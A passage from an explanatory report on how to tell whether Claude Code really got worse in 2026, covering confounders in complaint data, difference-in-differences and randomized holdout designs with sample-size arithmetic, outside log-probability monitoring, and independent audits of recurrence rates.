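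Others suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save money. Anthropic denied deliberately degrading its models and said it had documented the technical causes in full. It had announced the first change in a message inside Claude Code, which weakens the charge of secrecy about that change. Users got no such notice of the bug, but nobody could have warned them before it was discovered.

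Anthropic could still have told developers earlier that it was investigating. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre argues that developers need such notices even before a company knows the cause, because otherwise they waste time looking for faults in their own code. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version, test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more broadly, and release risky changes gradually.

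### Separating model faults from other changes

A rise in complaints doesn't prove that a model has become worse. Claude had gained many new users after Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, and new users may struggle with different things. News about a decline can also lead people to blame the model for ordinary mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that users had become accustomed to Claude and noticed its flaws more. That theory could explain some of the complaints, but not the 3% drop in the later tests.

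The mix of tasks changes too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. If 30% of these sessions led to a recurring problem, compared with 10% of others, the overall rate would fall from 16.6% to 13.8% even if Claude did not improve. A fault that raised both rates by 2.8 percentage points would then bring the overall rate back to 16.6%, and anyone tracking only that rate would miss the fault.

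A comparison across releases should therefore match similar users and tasks. The same study does this when it compares people with different levels of expertise, using only sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation. Two releases usually can't be matched by month, because one replaces the other. METR's sample covers the weeks before and after a release, which keeps the gap short, but a news story in the same week could still affect the comparison.

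A control group can account for such events if the fault doesn't affect it. The effect of the fault is then

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (control after − control before).

Suppose the recurrence rate rises from 10% to 18% among people who resume idle conversations and from 8% to 10% among people who always start new ones. The bug's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. The 2-point rise common to both groups may come from publicity or harder tasks. The estimate is valid only if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the bug. People who resume old conversations may be heavier users who read more of the complaints online, so the company should check that the two rates moved together in earlier months.

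Random assignment is more reliable. When Anthropic releases a change gradually, it could keep a random set of users on the old version for a few weeks. Both groups would see the same headlines and have a similar mix of newcomers and tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in a rate of about p, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

users. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,900 users per group. But if the fault affects only a tenth of users, the overall rise shrinks to 0.2 points, and the company needs about 360,000 per group. This is one reason to report recurring problems separately for resumed conversations, each product version and each default setting. A total that covers everyone can hide a serious fault in one of them.

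Any comparison should count failed attempts as well as complaints, because complaints also depend on users' moods. The amount of swearing recorded on Claude Code's dashboard would rise if the news made people angrier, but the news would not affect whether a program passes its tests.

### Checking the figures from outside

Outside researchers could not have verified a recurrence rate through the 2026 pilot. They were free to publish unwelcome results, but Anthropic drew the samples and ran the analysis, and nobody could compare the categories with the underlying conversations. The Imperial College audit checked whether the results exposed users, not whether the counts were right. Anthropic has published the grouped data, so others can check the researchers' conclusions but not the grouping.

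Outsiders can monitor some changes without a company's help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months. It tracked the probabilities the models gave to a single word or word fragment, because a shift in these can reveal that a model has changed. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year. This method would have missed all three Claude Code faults, because they were in the product and did not affect Anthropic's API, which gives developers direct access to the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a published safety evaluation may describe a different version from the one people are using.

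Customers can analyse their own records, as Laurenzo did, but they see only their own work. Outside measurements can also differ widely. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, using a figure that combined defects, security problems and completed tasks. The security company Veracode compared models rather than versions of Claude Code, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two results don't contradict each other because they measure different things, but neither measures how many users kept returning with the same problem.

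Only someone with access to the accounts can check that. An independent auditor could work on the company's systems, randomly sample users who had agreed to take part, and read all their sessions on one problem. The auditor would check whether the software had linked the right sessions and recognised the failed attempts, then publish the error rates without releasing any conversations. The auditor could also open test accounts with a known recurring fault, such as the shop owner's, and check whether the company's system counts those accounts as stuck.
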